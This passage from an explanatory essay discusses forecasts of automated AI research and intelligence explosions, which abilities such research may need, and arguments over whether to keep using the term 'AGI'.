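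Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the people best placed to judge disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in the late summer of 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but not on what would happen afterwards. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe that their work will soon change the world.

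METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute gave eight experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical results about AI's research ability and asked what would follow from each. Even given the same hypothetical results, the experts disagreed about how much automating AI research would accelerate progress. So measuring AI's share of the work more accurately, as Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to do, won't settle the disagreement by itself.

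### Research may need the abilities that lag

AI 2027's route avoids waiting for general AI only if AI research doesn't need the abilities AI is worst at, and it may well need them. Todd's list of weaknesses in early 2026 included novel research, learning from experience over more than about a week, and judging how confident to be in a statement. A research project goes on for months, most of its ideas fail, and much of what the researchers gain is what they learn from those failures. Research also has no known answers to check against, and Mollick found Fable 5.2's judgement lacking in that kind of work.

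The speed-up formula makes the objection more precise. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast and people do the remaining 10% at their usual pace, research as a whole goes about nine times as fast, which is a huge gain but well short of 25 times. For a 25-fold speed-up, at most 4% of the original work can stay at human speed, however fast the rest becomes. Work that depends on a single lagging ability could easily make up more than 4% of research.

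An AI with poor taste could try to compensate by running many more experiments, but experiments in AI research use a lot of computing power. A company that replaces a thousand researchers with a million copies of a model still has the same number of chips to divide among them. Poor taste is therefore a bigger handicap in AI research than in mathematics, where failed attempts waste little.

HotNews reports that Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian in January 2026 that many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's performance is. The longer timelines didn't last, but he was right that unevenness matters for the forecast.

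The AI Futures Project treats research taste as a separate stage after coding, and its automated coder doesn't need any, so the objection has little force against the first milestone and more against the second. The objection also doesn't make AGI a precondition again. A superhuman AI researcher needs taste and some way of remembering what it has tried, but it can be very bad at folding laundry, comforting a patient or assembling a model Ferrari. Todd gave about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research would exist before 2029, and thought it could arrive before AI that can do most other jobs.

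### Whether to stop saying "AGI"

Helen Toner argued in 2026 that the term "AGI", which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, has outlived its usefulness. The vagueness did no harm while AGI was far off, because every definition described something more general than programs that only filtered spam or read postcodes. But AI has improved unevenly, so it now meets some people's definitions and is far from meeting others'. One person who says "after AGI" may be thinking of a chatbot with a search engine, and another of a machine that can run civilisation by itself.

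She recommends naming the event that one expects to change things, and why. Her examples are:

- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion;
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses;
- self-sufficient AI, which no longer needs people to supply energy or chips and could therefore do without them;
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

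An uneven AI could reach these milestones in almost any order. It might automate AI research without being conscious, or while still relying on people to build power stations. A single date for "AGI" hides this and can badly mislead a government. If automated research comes first, a government that prepares for job losses in 2050 because of the Forecasting Research Institute's median would be preparing for the wrong event.

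Specific milestones have this problem too. "As adaptable as humans" has the same gaps as "human-level". Automated AI research is better defined, but a company could automate all of its current research and the freed researchers could then invent new work for themselves. The AI Futures Project's test for an automated coder is more robust because it describes a choice somebody could actually face, between giving up the engineers and giving up the AI.

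The RAND review supports Toner only in part. Sarma and colleagues find that differing definitions cause only some of the disagreement about dates. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The review also considers the methods immature, because hardly any long-range forecast has reached its date, so nobody can check which forecasters are well calibrated. Language models drafted most of the review's text under the researchers' direction. That doesn't invalidate these points, but it is a reason to check the review's details, as with the occupations question.

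Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for several possible futures and to decide in advance what would make them change course. They suggest two triggers: AI that completes weeks-long software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's measure, the second was about halfway to being met in August 2026, if "leads" in that measure means roughly the same as "substantially automates". Governments can't use a trigger if only the company can see whether it has been met, so the review calls for companies to develop standard measurements that they could share.

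Todd agrees that precise terms are better where people will use them, but he wants to keep a word for the human level. He argues that an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive. One that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species, and economic growth might behave quite differently afterwards. He also worries that calling today's models AGI makes the real thing sound harmless. If people are told AGI is already here and life goes on much as before, they may conclude that the warnings were overblown.

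The first reason is the stronger one, because some consequences depend on breadth. When machines took over weaving, weavers could move to other work. If AI can do only 80% of jobs, people can in principle still retrain for the other 20%. They lose that option once AI can do practically all jobs, and a milestone limited to AI research or coding doesn't mark that point. For questions about the long-run value of human labour, then, the last ability AI acquires matters most, and a definition that requires it is appropriate.
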